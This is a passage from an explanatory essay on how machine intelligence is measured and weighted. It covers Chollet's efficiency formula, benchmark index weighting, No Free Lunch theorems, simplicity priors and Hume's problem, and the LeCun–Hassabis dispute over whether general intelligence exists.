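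Within that scope, he wants to measure how efficiently a system learns rather than how skilled it is, because programmers can give it skill by building in the answers or supplying unlimited practice. He gives the example of a program that stores situations with good responses and, in a new situation, uses the response stored for the most similar one. With enough stored situations it can play any video game, yet it barely generalizes.

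Chollet's formula, with his symbols for the fraction written out in words, is

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\, \frac{\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}} \right]$$

The average is over the tasks $T$ in the scope, where $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task and $\omega_T$ is the value we place on solving it. The sum is over the courses of training $C$ that bring the system to that level, each with probability $p_C$. A system that learns the task only half the time therefore gets about half the credit.

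The three quantities in the fraction all refer to the shortest program that solves the task:

- *Priors* are the share of this program that the system contained before training.
- *Experience* is the relevant new information that the system receives in training, as a share of the program's length. If the system fails to absorb something and has to see it again, the information counts again.
- *Generalization difficulty* is the share of the program that remains to be found, given the system's starting state and the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training.

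Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long, and three systems all end up with it. Each system's priors and experience, measured as fractions of those 1,000 bits, must add up to at least 1, because together they must supply the whole solution. The values in the table are invented to fit that limit.

| System | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Score on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
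| Quick novice | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Slow novice | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| Expert | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The slow novice loses points because it needed to be taught each lesson twice. The expert received the least training but scores lowest, because its designers had left it little to work out.

Chollet says explicitly that $\omega_T$ is subjective. To measure human-like intelligence, he would give a high value to tasks that matter to people and no value to tasks irrelevant to human experience. This weights tasks by importance, and the theorem does not apply because most reshufflings of a human task are meaningless and get zero weight.

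Generalization difficulty works as a second weight. A task that only repeats the training has a difficulty of zero and adds nothing to the score, however common or important it is. If the clinic's programs were trained on every kind of cold, colds don't count in the comparison, although they are 98% of the calls. That makes sense for a measure of learning, but the clinic can't tell from the score which program to install.

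A fair comparison also requires that people and machines start with similar knowledge. Chollet relies on Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about the assumptions that humans are born with. It covers objects and how they move, agents that pursue goals, small numbers, and basic geometry such as distance and inside versus outside. A test should assume only these four kinds of knowledge, which excludes things people learn later, such as language, arrows and chess. He accepts that psychologists haven't settled the list. He built a benchmark on these principles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which the test-taker must work out how to respond to grids.

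The usual objection to a measure like this is that it is parochial. In 2011, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argued that copying the environments of adults or small children abandons the goal of a non-human definition and "would be useless far beyond human intelligence". Chollet replies in effect that the goal was unsound, since the value of one scope over another is "entirely subjective" and we wouldn't recognize intelligence in a system whose scope never overlapped with ours. He allows that a system could generalize better than people do or cover a broader scope.

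This reply is persuasive about why a score needs a scope, but it doesn't explain where the scope should end. People can learn to prove theorems about spaces with 17 dimensions, though most never need to, and the formula doesn't determine whether such tasks are human-relevant. The scope also has to be the same for every system in a comparison. If each system's score were averaged only over the tasks it can learn, a system that learned one task very efficiently would beat a system that learned that task equally well and a thousand others slightly less efficiently. Since the formula measures programs in bits, its value can't be computed exactly and depends on a reference machine.

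### The weights inside a published index

Anyone who averages test results is weighting them, even without a theory of the weights. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, publishes an Intelligence Index that combines several benchmarks into one number. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, version 4.0 of the index averaged ten benchmarks. It dropped three widely used tests that the best models had largely mastered and added tests of economically useful work, recalling facts without guessing, and reasoning.

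Replacing mastered tests is reasonable if the aim is to tell the leading models apart. If they all score between 95% and 97% on a test that makes up a tenth of the index, that test can separate them by at most 0.2 points. But how well a test separates models is a third basis for weighting, and it has little to do with how common or important the task is, since a task that every model handles well may still be the one people need most often.

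The marking method also introduces weights. Version 4.2 added GDP.pdf, a benchmark of questions about long professional documents, with 1,275 marking criteria written by experts. A model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion for it. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 33.2% of the tasks, against 28.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 26.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

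All-or-nothing marking enlarges small differences between models. If each task had 13 criteria and a model met each of them independently 92% of the time, it would pass 34% of the tasks. At 90%, it would pass only 25%. The rule can also reverse a ranking. A model that misses exactly one of the 13 criteria in every task scores 0%, while a model that does half the tasks perfectly and meets no criteria in the rest scores 50%. Counting criteria instead would give them 92% and 50%. A client who can't use a report with a single error would prefer the all-or-nothing rule, but an editor who checks everything anyway would not.

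In September 2026, Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.3, which uses a newer edition of Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, and adds a benchmark called AutomationBench-AA. According to a copy of the announcement in the newsletter The Code, the new benchmark replaced τ³-Banking and consists of 657 business workflows in simulated versions of applications such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. The company also changed Terminal-Bench's harness, the software through which a model carries out its actions. A new harness can change a model's score even if the model and the tasks stay the same.

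Scores from different versions are therefore not comparable. GPT-5.2 led version 4.0 with 51, and Claude Opus 5 has 51 on version 4.3, but they took different tests, so the equal scores don't mean they are equally capable. Within version 4.3, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra share the lead at 53, two points ahead of Opus 5. In an equally weighted average of ten tests, replacing one test with another on which Opus 5 did 20 points better relative to the leaders would close that gap.

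The tie for first place also depends on how the tests are weighted. Astra is seven points ahead of Fable 5.1 on GDP.pdf, so unless rounding hides a small lead, Fable 5.1 must make up the difference on other tests. Giving GDP.pdf more weight would put Astra first, and removing it would put Fable 5.1 first. A law firm that mainly needs answers from long documents has a reason to choose Astra regardless of the average.

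## Whether the order in the real world justifies a weighting

Weights based on frequency or importance reflect one particular setting, such as a clinic. A more ambitious idea is that the order in the universe as a whole supports some weights over others. The world is far more regular than a function picked at random, so perhaps an intelligence score should give regular environments more weight.

The idea that order in the real world justifies a weighting combines three claims: that the world has structure, that this structure is simplicity (problems with short descriptions come up more often), and that a measure of intelligence should use this structure. The evidence for each is different, and someone can accept that the world has structure while rejecting the rest.

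### The low-entropy argument

Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant* gives a short version of the case. (Arbital was an explanatory website, and Yudkowsky wrote many of its pages.) For every universe in which an action earns you $5, there is another in which the same action costs you $5, so no strategy comes out ahead in all of them. According to the page, this holds for universes in general, but "we happen to live in a low-entropy universe", which is much more predictable than one with its atoms placed at random.

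Entropy here measures how evenly a weighting spreads over the possibilities. If all 823,543 ways to fill the seven boxes have equal weight, the entropy is 19.7 bits, the highest possible value. In only 3,387 of these fillings do neighbouring boxes never differ by more than one coin, and equal weights on those alone have an entropy of 11.7 bits. Under this weighting, Climber, which follows rising values, and Descender, which does the opposite, no longer tie, with Climber finding 4.62 coins on average and Descender 4.44.

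The claim that the world has structure is hard to deny, and anyone who expects a dropped cup to fall already accepts it. Arbital also allows that some impossibility results hold in our universe. For example, the second law of thermodynamics rules out perpetual-motion machines.

### Order of which kind

A row can be highly ordered in other ways. If neighbouring boxes always differ by at least three coins, 5,192 fillings remain and the entropy is 12.3 bits. The table compares four players on these jagged rows and on the gentle rows above. The new player, Spacer, always opens boxes 1, 4 and 7.

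| Player | All fillings | Gentle rows | Jagged rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 5.71 | 4.53 | 6.38 |
| Climber | 5.71 | 4.62 | 6.25 |
| Descender | 5.71 | 4.44 | 6.56 |
| Spacer | 5.71 | 4.85 | 6.29 |

Descender does worst on gentle rows and best on jagged ones. It always opens its third box next to the emptier of the first two, and in a jagged row a nearly empty box usually has full neighbours. Climber does worst on jagged rows. Spacer beats Climber even on gentle rows because it opens a third box further away, while a box close to the others usually holds a similar amount.

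This is why Wolpert and Macready warn that structure doesn't help us choose an optimizer until we know what the structure is. Advantages cancel out over all weightings because, if we treat all weightings alike, each of the $N$ problems has an average weight of $1/N$ by symmetry. The average score over all weightings is therefore the score under equal weights, which is the same for every optimizer.

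Wolpert writes in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021) that the main message of the theorems is that, loosely speaking, there are "as many priors" under which algorithm A learns better than B as the other way round. He doesn't claim that the universe is random, and in 1996 he had already written that some algorithms do better in practice because probabilities are uneven.

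Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, reply that averaging over weightings doesn't settle the dispute, because anyone who doubts that all problems deserve equal weight can doubt, for the same reason, that all weightings do. Wolpert put the burden of proof on people who use a particular algorithm, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald think he must justify his own average too. They also see little reason to believe that some objective distribution generates learning problems.

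This is a good answer to the claim that all algorithms are equally sensible, but it doesn't justify using the low-entropy argument to choose weights. The gentle and jagged rows both describe low-entropy worlds, yet the players rank differently in them. A tester needs evidence about which kind of order the real world has.

### Evidence from physics and from data

Some of that evidence comes from physics. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, asked how neural networks of practical size can be useful when there are so many more possible functions than such networks can represent. There are $2^{2^n}$ functions that give a yes or no for $n$ yes-or-no inputs, so it takes $2^n$ bits to write down a typical one. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) quotes them as saying that this is more bits than there are atoms in our universe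 when $n$ is above 260. A black-and-white picture of 17 by 17 pixels has 289 inputs. Since networks recognize objects in much larger pictures, the functions that people want must be a tiny and unusual subset of the possible ones.

*Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) states in its summary that the problems of interest typically have low-dimensional polynomial Hamiltonians, and that this is a general property of our universe. A Hamiltonian is a function that gives the energy of a physical system. If it is a polynomial, a short list of numbers can describe it. With 260 variables and no term that multiplies more than two of them, it needs at most 34,191 numbers, compared with the $2^{260}$ bits that a typical function needs. This argument is much stronger for pictures of physical objects than for tax law or jokes.

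In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) looked for structure in real data sets by using trained networks as compression programs. If a network gives probability $p$ to the correct label of an object, a good code can store that label in about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. The total length is the sum of these amounts, plus the bits needed for the network and the decoding software. If this total is smaller than a plain list of the labels, the labels have a pattern.

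One data set that Goldblum and colleagues used was CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. Listing the labels without compression takes 3.32 bits each, or about 199,000 bits in total. If someone had assigned the labels at random, the chance of saving even 100 bits would be less than one in $10^{29}$. The networks saved far more than that on CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100 and most of the tables of data tested, so the researchers could reject random labelling with extremely high confidence.

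Goldblum and colleagues also trained image networks on tables of data about subjects such as airline delays and clicks on adverts, turning each column into one pixel. Neighbouring pixels then have no special relation to each other, which removes the pattern these networks are built to exploit. The networks still predicted well, and the researchers conclude that data from very different fields share a good deal of structure.

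The main weakness of this evidence is that people collect and publish data when they expect to learn something from them, and nobody has a reason to publish a table of random labels. Arbital's page gives a similar case, in which finding the lowest-energy shape of a chain of amino acids is very hard in general, but living things mostly use proteins that fold reliably. Compressible data sets therefore show that the problems people choose to work on have structure, which is a narrower claim than that the universe has structure.

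We also couldn't identify the structure of real rows just from finding that they compress well. Gentle and jagged rows both have much shorter descriptions than typical rows, so we still wouldn't know whether to send Climber or Descender.

Further experiments tested whether language models themselves have a bias toward simplicity. GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that need longer formulas. The sequence 0, 3, 8, 15, for example, has the short formula $(2+i)\times i$. An untrained GPT-2, with random parameters, also gave higher probabilities to repetitive strings of digits. This bias came from its design, since it had not been trained on any data. The experiments with untrained networks are therefore evidence about networks, and they bear on the world only insofar as networks with this bias succeed on real data.

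### Whether the structure is simplicity

Goldblum and colleagues link simplicity to success through a formula that limits how much worse a learned rule can do on new examples than it did in training. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{error on new examples} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

Here $h$ is the rule, $n$ is the number of training examples, and $P(h)$ is a weight that someone gave the rule before seeing the examples. Goldblum and colleagues give higher weights to rules with shorter programs. With 100,000 examples and $\delta = 0.01$, a rule with a weight of $2^{-1000}$ can do at most about 6 percentage points worse than in training.

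But the formula works for any weights fixed in advance. If we gave high weights to a family of long, clumsy programs, those programs would get the tight limits. The support for favoring simplicity therefore comes from the observation that rules with short descriptions also had low training error on particular real data sets, and not from the mathematics.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, criticize a common explanation of why large networks can fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new cases, which is that a network picks the simplest of the many rules that fit. In the older theory of learning, simplicity is a property of the whole collection of rules under consideration. If the collection is simple, meaning small or inflexible, theorems guarantee that a rule's training errors are a fair guide to its errors on new cases.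 The newer explanation applies the word to individual rules, for which Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no such theorem. They think this explanation relies on the word "simplicity" in place of a theorem.

Weighting environments by simplicity has the same gap, because Legg and Hutter's measure also assigns complexity to individual objects. The older theorems don't assume that the truth is simple, so they don't support the idea that simple environments are common.

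Recent work on neural networks gives this idea mixed support. Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 study by Mingard and colleagues, who found that some networks have biases similar to those of a popular compression algorithm, and that these biases generally match real data. He finds the match interesting and possibly significant, but sees little use in treating it as a stand-in for a single universal bias toward simplicity. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) presents the common practice of keeping a network's weights small as a strong bias toward short programs, with the usual caveat that program length depends on the programming language.

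Simple patterns can also mislead. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a network favors the pattern that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the pattern and correct its errors on the examples. Suppose a network could recognize cows by the grass behind them, a rule that takes 20 bits to describe and 0.5 bits per picture to correct. Recognizing the animal's shape takes 520 bits to describe but only 0.1 bits per picture to correct. The grass rule has the lower total until there are 1,250 pictures, even though it fails when a cow stands on a beach. More data helps in such cases, but when the complex pattern is the unreliable one, a shortage of data keeps the network from learning it. On a partly artificial benchmark, real networks switched between patterns in the same order as an ideal compressor would.

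### Two economists on Occam's razor

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski object to Legg and Hutter's weights. They welcome the idea of judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but reject Occam's razor as a way to weight those environments. They find "simplicity" too vague, since people interpret it very differently, and they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simple environments or hypotheses are more likely to be true. They add that simplicity and complexity exist side by side at every level of nature, with particles combining to form galaxies and cells to form mammals.

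The charge of vagueness is only partly fair, because Kolmogorov complexity is exact once we have chosen a language. The examples of galaxies and mammals are also weak evidence, since simple laws can produce intricate things. The point about the missing foundation is stronger. The closest thing to a foundation is the evidence from compressed data sets. But that evidence concerns labels for pictures and tables, whereas Legg and Hutter's weights apply to environments that respond to an agent's actions.

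As an alternative, Dominitz and Manski propose ordinary decision theory. The decision maker lists the available actions and the possible states of the world, and works out how good each action would be in each state. They then eliminate every *dominated* action, meaning one for which some other action is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. There is no single best way to choose among the remaining actions, only at most reasonable ways.

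We can apply this to the four players by treating gentle and jagged rows as the two possible states. Spacer beats Climber in both, so we can rule out Climber whatever the probability of each state. That leaves Sweep, Descender and Spacer. If we judge them by their worst result, or by their largest shortfall from the best player in each state, Spacer wins. Someone who thinks jagged rows are much more likely would still choose Descender.

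This method needs no weights for the two states, but it gives a shortlist, whereas Legg and Hutter wanted a scale. The shortlist also depends heavily on which states are listed. If each of the 823,543 fillings is a separate state, the No Free Lunch theorem ensures that nobody is eliminated. The averages for gentle and jagged rows avoid this only by giving equal weight to every filling within each kind.

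### Hume's problem

All the evidence for order in the world comes from the past, and Hume asked what justifies expecting that order to continue. Logic alone can't prove that it will, because a future unlike the past involves no contradiction. The past success of such expectations can't justify them either, because using past success as a guide already assumes that the order will continue.

Suppose a coin has landed heads 40 times in a row. Someone who gives equal weight to every possible sequence of tosses still thinks the next toss has a one-half chance of landing heads. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report the philosopher Gerhard Schurz's conclusion that such a person is not neutral but certain in advance that the world is irregular. Someone who instead starts with a one-in-a-million chance that the coin always lands heads, and otherwise thinks it fair, will put the odds after 40 heads at about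 1.1 million to one in favour of "always heads".

We need very little faith to learn from the record, but we still need to decide where to put that faith. After 40 heads in a row, the rules "always heads" and "heads for 40 tosses, then always tails" fit the record equally well. If both rules start with equal weight, the 40 tosses give no reason to prefer one to the other. Most people would give the second rule much less weight, but they didn't learn to do so from the tosses.

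Sterkenburg and Grünwald try to limit the damage by denying that learning depends on one large assumption about the world. They draw on the philosophers Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha. Every inference from experience needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that there is one assumption that every inference needs. (Every lock needs a key, but no single key has to open them all.)

Wolpert treats a learning algorithm as something that takes in data and produces a conclusion. Many standard methods also take in a *model*, in the simplest case a list of candidate rules chosen by the user. Empirical risk minimization then picks the rule on the list that made the fewest errors on the data. If there are a million rules and 10,000 examples, its error rate on new cases is on average within about 2.6 percentage points of the best rule on the list. This holds for any source of examples, as long as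 all the examples are drawn from it independently. A method that picks the rule with the most errors ends up, on average, within the same margin of the worst rule.

This explains why one method is more sensible than the other without any general claim that the world is orderly. It is also consistent with the No Free Lunch theorems, because if the labels are random, the best and worst rules on the list are both wrong about half the time, so the two methods tie.

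A user with enough data can compare models without knowing the structure beforehand. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if someone tests 100 million models on 20,000 held-out examples, the best-scoring model's error rate on new cases will be within 3.4 percentage points of its test error rate, with a probability above 99%.

Wolpert points out that for any such method there are priors under which it does worse than guessing and its opposite does better. For example, if ten balls are drawn without replacement from a bag of ten red and ten white, and eight of them are red, the next ball has an 80% chance of being white. A bet on the most common colour so far will probably lose. The guarantees don't cover this case because each draw changes what is left in the bag, so the draws are not independent. Whether a real source behaves like this bag is an empirical question.

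Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that their justification is only relative. It gives no reason to trust the list of rules or the assumption about sampling, and any such reason will rest on earlier inferences with their own assumptions. They conclude that the question of why machine learning works eventually becomes Hume's original problem. That seems right, and it means the theorems don't make Hume's problem any worse.

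### Schurz's reply to Hume and Wolpert's answer

Schurz claims in *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019) to have solved the problem of induction with *meta-induction*, which means judging methods of prediction by their track records and relying more on those that have done well. Computer scientists study such strategies under the name "learning from expert advice".

Wolpert illustrates the idea with a player who copies whichever forecaster is ahead. That player can do very badly. Suppose one forecaster is right on odd days and the other on even days, and the player breaks ties by copying whoever was right the day before. Each forecaster is right half the time, but the player is always wrong from the second day on. Better strategies divide their trust between the forecasters according to past success. A standard result is that, with two forecasters and 10,000 days, a well-chosen strategy of this kind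 makes on average at most about 59 more mistakes than the better forecaster, whatever the sequence of events.

Meta-induction guarantees that we'll do nearly as well as the best method we know of. This guarantee needs no prior, which is why Schurz thinks it escapes Hume's circle. Wolpert answers that if we average over all possible sequences, meta-induction is right half the time, like every other method. The two results are compatible because on most sequences every method we know of is right about half the time, so a strategy that keeps up with the best of them is too. Meta-induction therefore doesn't guarantee that any of these methods does better than chance.

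Wolpert classes the advantage as a head-to-head distinction, like the one that let optimizer Q avoid heavy defeats against P. He says that it gives no reason to prefer a method under conventional decision theory, and that it means little in real science, where researchers compare only a few theories and seldom switch between them. His point about science is fair, but his point about decision theory assumes that we are willing to average over sequences with some set of weights, which people who want a guarantee without a prior refuse to do.

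The two also disagree about which prior is reasonable. Schurz prefers equal weights for frequencies. With ten tosses, each number of heads from 0 to 10 then has a probability of 1/11, so a run of ten heads is as likely as all 252 sequences with five heads put together. Someone who uses this prior and sees nine heads in a row gives a tenth head a probability of 10/11. With equal weights for sequences, that probability would stay at 1/2.

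Wolpert objects that statistical physics gives equal weight to patterns, and that thousands of experiments support this. In a simple model of a magnet, for instance, each atom points up or down and all patterns count equally, which makes an even mixture of ups and downs overwhelmingly likely. This is a useful correction to the low-entropy argument, since equal weights describe some parts of our universe well. The objection is weaker against Schurz, because physicists trust equal weights for such systems on the grounds that those weights have worked in past experiments, and equal weights everywhere would make that kind of inference from experience impossible.

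### Scores that do not claim to be forecasts

A weighting has to match the world if it serves as a prediction, but it may not need to if it is part of a score. A driving examiner includes an emergency stop in every test to see whether drivers can make one, without expecting them to make one on every trip. Similarly, Legg and Hutter could keep their weights without believing that simple environments are common. They want to reward the use of Occam's razor even where it fails, as in the game with the banknotes, and for that purpose they don't need the foundation that Dominitz and Manski find missing.

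This defence works when people use a score only as a definition, but it is weaker when they use the score to make decisions. Suppose an agency tests players on gentle rows and certifies that Climber is better than Descender. The certificate is accurate, but a customer whose rows are jagged will lose about 0.3 coins a game by relying on it. The customer wanted a forecast, and the agency's reasons for choosing gentle rows don't improve it.

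A purpose can also be chosen to favor a particular system. Descender's maker could say that the purpose is to measure skill on jagged rows. Any two optimizers with different grades each beat the other on some problems, so there is always a purpose that puts a given product ahead of a given rival. An appeal to purpose is therefore convincing only if the people who set the purpose had reasons that don't depend on which system wins.

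An intelligence score is hard to treat as purely a matter of definition, because people who hear that one system is more intelligent than another expect it to do better on tasks that nobody has tested yet. The choice of weights therefore has to be justified by how well the score predicts performance on those tasks. If the tasks are those of ordinary human life, simplicity weights look like a poor choice, because they give almost no weight to environments that contain other agents, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues complained.

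The prediction can still cover much less than the whole universe. A customer who knows that the rows are either gentle or jagged can check one by opening two neighbouring boxes. If they differ by at most one coin, the row is gentle, and if they differ by three or more, it is jagged. The customer then knows which test results apply to this row. Using the same results for next year's rows assumes that those rows will be of the same kind, which the customer has to judge from knowledge of where the rows come from.

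## Whether the theorem rules out general intelligence

Several prominent AI researchers think the No Free Lunch theorem proves that no system, human or artificial, has general intelligence. Others reply that the theorem has almost nothing to do with the question. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "general", which the two sides use in at least four ways.

### Four meanings of "general"

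| A general system is one that is... | Does the theorem exclude it? |
|---|---|
| best on every problem | Yes |
| above average when all problems count equally | Yes |
| strong under the weights of our world | No |
| able to learn any computable task, given enough time and memory | No |

Any two optimizers whose grades differ each beat the other on some problem. An optimizer can therefore be best on every problem only if all optimizers get the same grades as it does. The theorem directly rules out being above average when all problems have equal weight.

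The theorem covers only weightings that give every reshuffling of a problem the same weight, and the weights of our world are very unlikely to do that. For example, in a world made up of only the four problems whose values never decrease from a to b to c, no optimizer does better than one that tries c and then b. That optimizer is only average over all eight problems.

The last meaning concerns what a system can do eventually, while the theorem compares optimizers after a limited number of tries. A player who opens all seven boxes, in any order, finds the one with the most coins in every one of the 823,543 fillings. In this setting every optimizer is general in the last sense, even one that chooses at random, so this sense doesn't distinguish a clever optimizer from one that simply tries every option.

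### Chollet's octopus and Yudkowsky's coins

In 2017, before he proposed his own measure of intelligence, Chollet argued in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* against the idea that an AI slightly better than humans at solving problems could quickly improve itself far beyond them. One of his premises was that general intelligence doesn't exist. He said we know this "for a fact" from the No Free Lunch theorem, because no algorithm beats random chance across all possible problems. He concluded that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. In his view, humans are specialized in being human, just as octopuses are in being octopuses. He doubted that a newborn human brain, put in an octopus's body, would even learn to use its eight legs.

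The premise about chance is correct, but it concerns equal weights over all problems, while the conclusion is about intelligence in any sense. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky argued that some problems are more general than others in the universe we live in. He illustrated this with rules for predicting a coin that may not be fair.

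The narrowest rule always gives heads a probability of 73%. *Laplace's rule* learns from the tosses. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, it gives heads a probability of

$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

The reply doesn't give the rules' losses, but they are easy to calculate with log loss, which is higher the less probability a forecaster gave to what happened. The table shows the total loss over 1,000 tosses.

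| Heads in 1,000 tosses | Always 50% | Always 73% | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 730 | 1,000 | 841 | 846 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 1,172 | 1,005 |
| 70 | 1,000 | 1,789 | 372 |

The specialist beats Laplace's rule by 5 bits on its own coin and loses to it by more than 1,400 bits on the coin that rarely lands heads. For any sequence of 1,000 tosses, Laplace's rule loses at most about 10 bits more than the best fixed percentage, even if we choose that percentage after seeing the tosses.

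Even in a world without patterns, Laplace's rule does only slightly worse than always predicting 50%. If all sequences of 1,000 coin tosses are equally likely, it loses about 1,004 bits on average, against 1,000 for always predicting 50%. The two would tie if we counted only right and wrong guesses, but log loss depends on the stated probabilities. MIRI's page makes the same point without the numbers, and adds that we don't live in such a world.

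Yudkowsky ranks rules by the range of environments they can handle. A person can notice that a sequence repeats heads, tails, tails, while Laplace's rule only learns that a third of the tosses are heads. Solomonoff's uncomputable predictor would be more general still. This ranking relies partly on the low-entropy argument, because it counts only environments that the real world is likely to produce. The guarantee for Laplace's rule holds for every sequence, so it doesn't need that argument.

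Yudkowsky also uses the coins to answer the octopus example. The part of the brain that controls movement might be like the 73% rule and unable to learn anything else. Or it might be like Laplace's rule after 72 heads and 26 tails, which starts at 73% but can change. On a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, its estimate would fall to about 13% after 1,000 tosses and 7.7% after 10,000. Yudkowsky says this is an empirical question, but doubts that the answer matters much, because people have learned to fly aeroplanes and walk on the Moon without evolving to do either.

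This is a good reply to the argument from the theorem. It doesn't show that an intelligence explosion will happen, and Yudkowsky says he isn't trying to show that. He points out that needing some experience to learn a task doesn't mean needing a lot of it. But learning the bias of a coin from little experience doesn't mean that someone could learn to run a hospital that way.

### Sequences that defeat a general predictor

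The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes goes further and writes in *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* that the theorem has "basically nothing to do with AGI" (artificial general intelligence). He imagines a person guessing the outputs of a function generated by rolling a die, where a hint about one output doesn't help with the others. Byrnes thinks that inventing technology or carrying out a plan in the real world is nothing like this.

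He accepts that even Solomonoff's predictor does worse than chance forever on some sequences, reasoning that its right and wrong guesses have to balance over all sequences. That argument works for sequences of any fixed length. For endless ones, a reader of the post gives a better argument, using Putnam's method of building a sequence by always choosing the digit that the predictor considers less likely.

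Another reader had tried at school to construct a sequence in which each digit breaks the simplest pattern so far. He started with 1, because the simplest sequence is all 0s. The next digit was 0, because the simplest sequence that starts with 1 is all 1s, and the third was 0, because 10 suggests 1010. Then he got stuck, because at some point the simplest explanation would become "he is breaking all patterns on purpose". A world like this would have to break every pattern, including the pattern of breaking patterns, and nobody has a practical reason to want a system that does well there.

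*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a forum post, also argues that the theorems are uninteresting as they stand, because we need systems that do well in most environments, not all. What counts as "most" depends on a weighting too, and if we count every function equally, most have no pattern that any system could use. The post then considers whether generalizing might be very hard for some other reason, and gives the example of organisations, which can do more than individuals but have blind spots of their own. Proof that generalizing is very hard would give sceptics of general intelligence a much stronger argument than the theorem does.

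### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him as saying, "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." In an earlier talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called the term AGI "kind of a misnomer" because human intelligence is specialized.

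His main example on the podcast was chess. He said people are bad at it compared with computers because they don't have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that, because of the theorem, any finite system in practice has to specialize to some extent in the problems it learns from. But he said that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and large AI models are approximately such systems. He also found it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess.

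LeCun and Hassabis use "general" in different senses. LeCun's chess example shows that people aren't the best at every problem, which Hassabis doesn't dispute. Hassabis means what a system could learn without practical limits, which the example doesn't address. Neither discusses how well a single system can do on the tasks that come up in our world, which is the question that matters most to users.

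LeCun repeated his view in Delhi in February 2026, saying that we think we are general "because we can only imagine problems we ourselves can understand", according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. People do notice their successes more easily than their gaps, but we can describe plenty of problems that we can't solve, such as memorizing a trillion random digits. We don't usually count this against human intelligence because almost nothing depends on being able to do it.

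LeCun and three colleagues set out the argument that month in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They reply to Hassabis that even if brains are approximately universal computers, limits on memory, time and attention let us handle only "a tiny sliver" of possible problems. They also argue that a definition of AGI that covers everything computable is not feasible, partly because of the theorem, and that one that covers only human tasks is not really general.

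The argument for the first half of the dilemma is too weak. Goldfeder and colleagues apply this half to Legg and Hutter's definition on the grounds that no finite system can be strong in every computable environment, but Legg and Hutter defined a scale, on which one agent can score higher than another without being strong everywhere. The theorem also doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's measure, because the measure gives simpler environments more weight.

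The second half depends on reserving the word "general" for systems that cover everything. Goldfeder and colleagues expect the objection that this is only about words, and reply that words matter when they define the goal of a field. They prefer the goal of "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns new tasks. Most people would call such a system very general. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open how to decide which tasks are useful, so their definition needs a weighting too.

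### No learner can learn everything computable

Hassabis's claim that a general system can learn anything computable could mean that the system can run a program for any task if someone supplies the program, as any ordinary computer with enough memory can. It could also mean that the system can discover the pattern from data by itself, but there is a limit to what it can learn this way, however much time it has.

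Gordon Belot studies this limit in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*. A learner sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses each digit before it appears. It has learned the sequence if it stops making mistakes after some point. Putnam's argument shows that every computable learner fails on some computable sequence. These results don't rely on weighting the sequences, so a critic can't reject them by choosing different weights.

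Belot shows that for every learner there is a more general one. For example, a learner that always guesses 1 learns every sequence that eventually consists only of 1s. A new learner can learn all of these and also a list of other sequences, such as 010101..., that a program can produce one after another. It starts by guessing 1. After a mistake, it copies the first listed sequence that matches the digits so far, and after the next mistake it goes back to guessing 1. The new learner still fails on some computable sequence, so it can be extended in the same way, and there is no most general learner.

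This lets us call one learner more general than another without any weighting, if it learns everything the other does and more. The comparison supports part of Yudkowsky's ranking, but many pairs of learners can't be compared this way. If one learner always guesses the opposite of the other, the two never learn the same sequence, and neither is more general.

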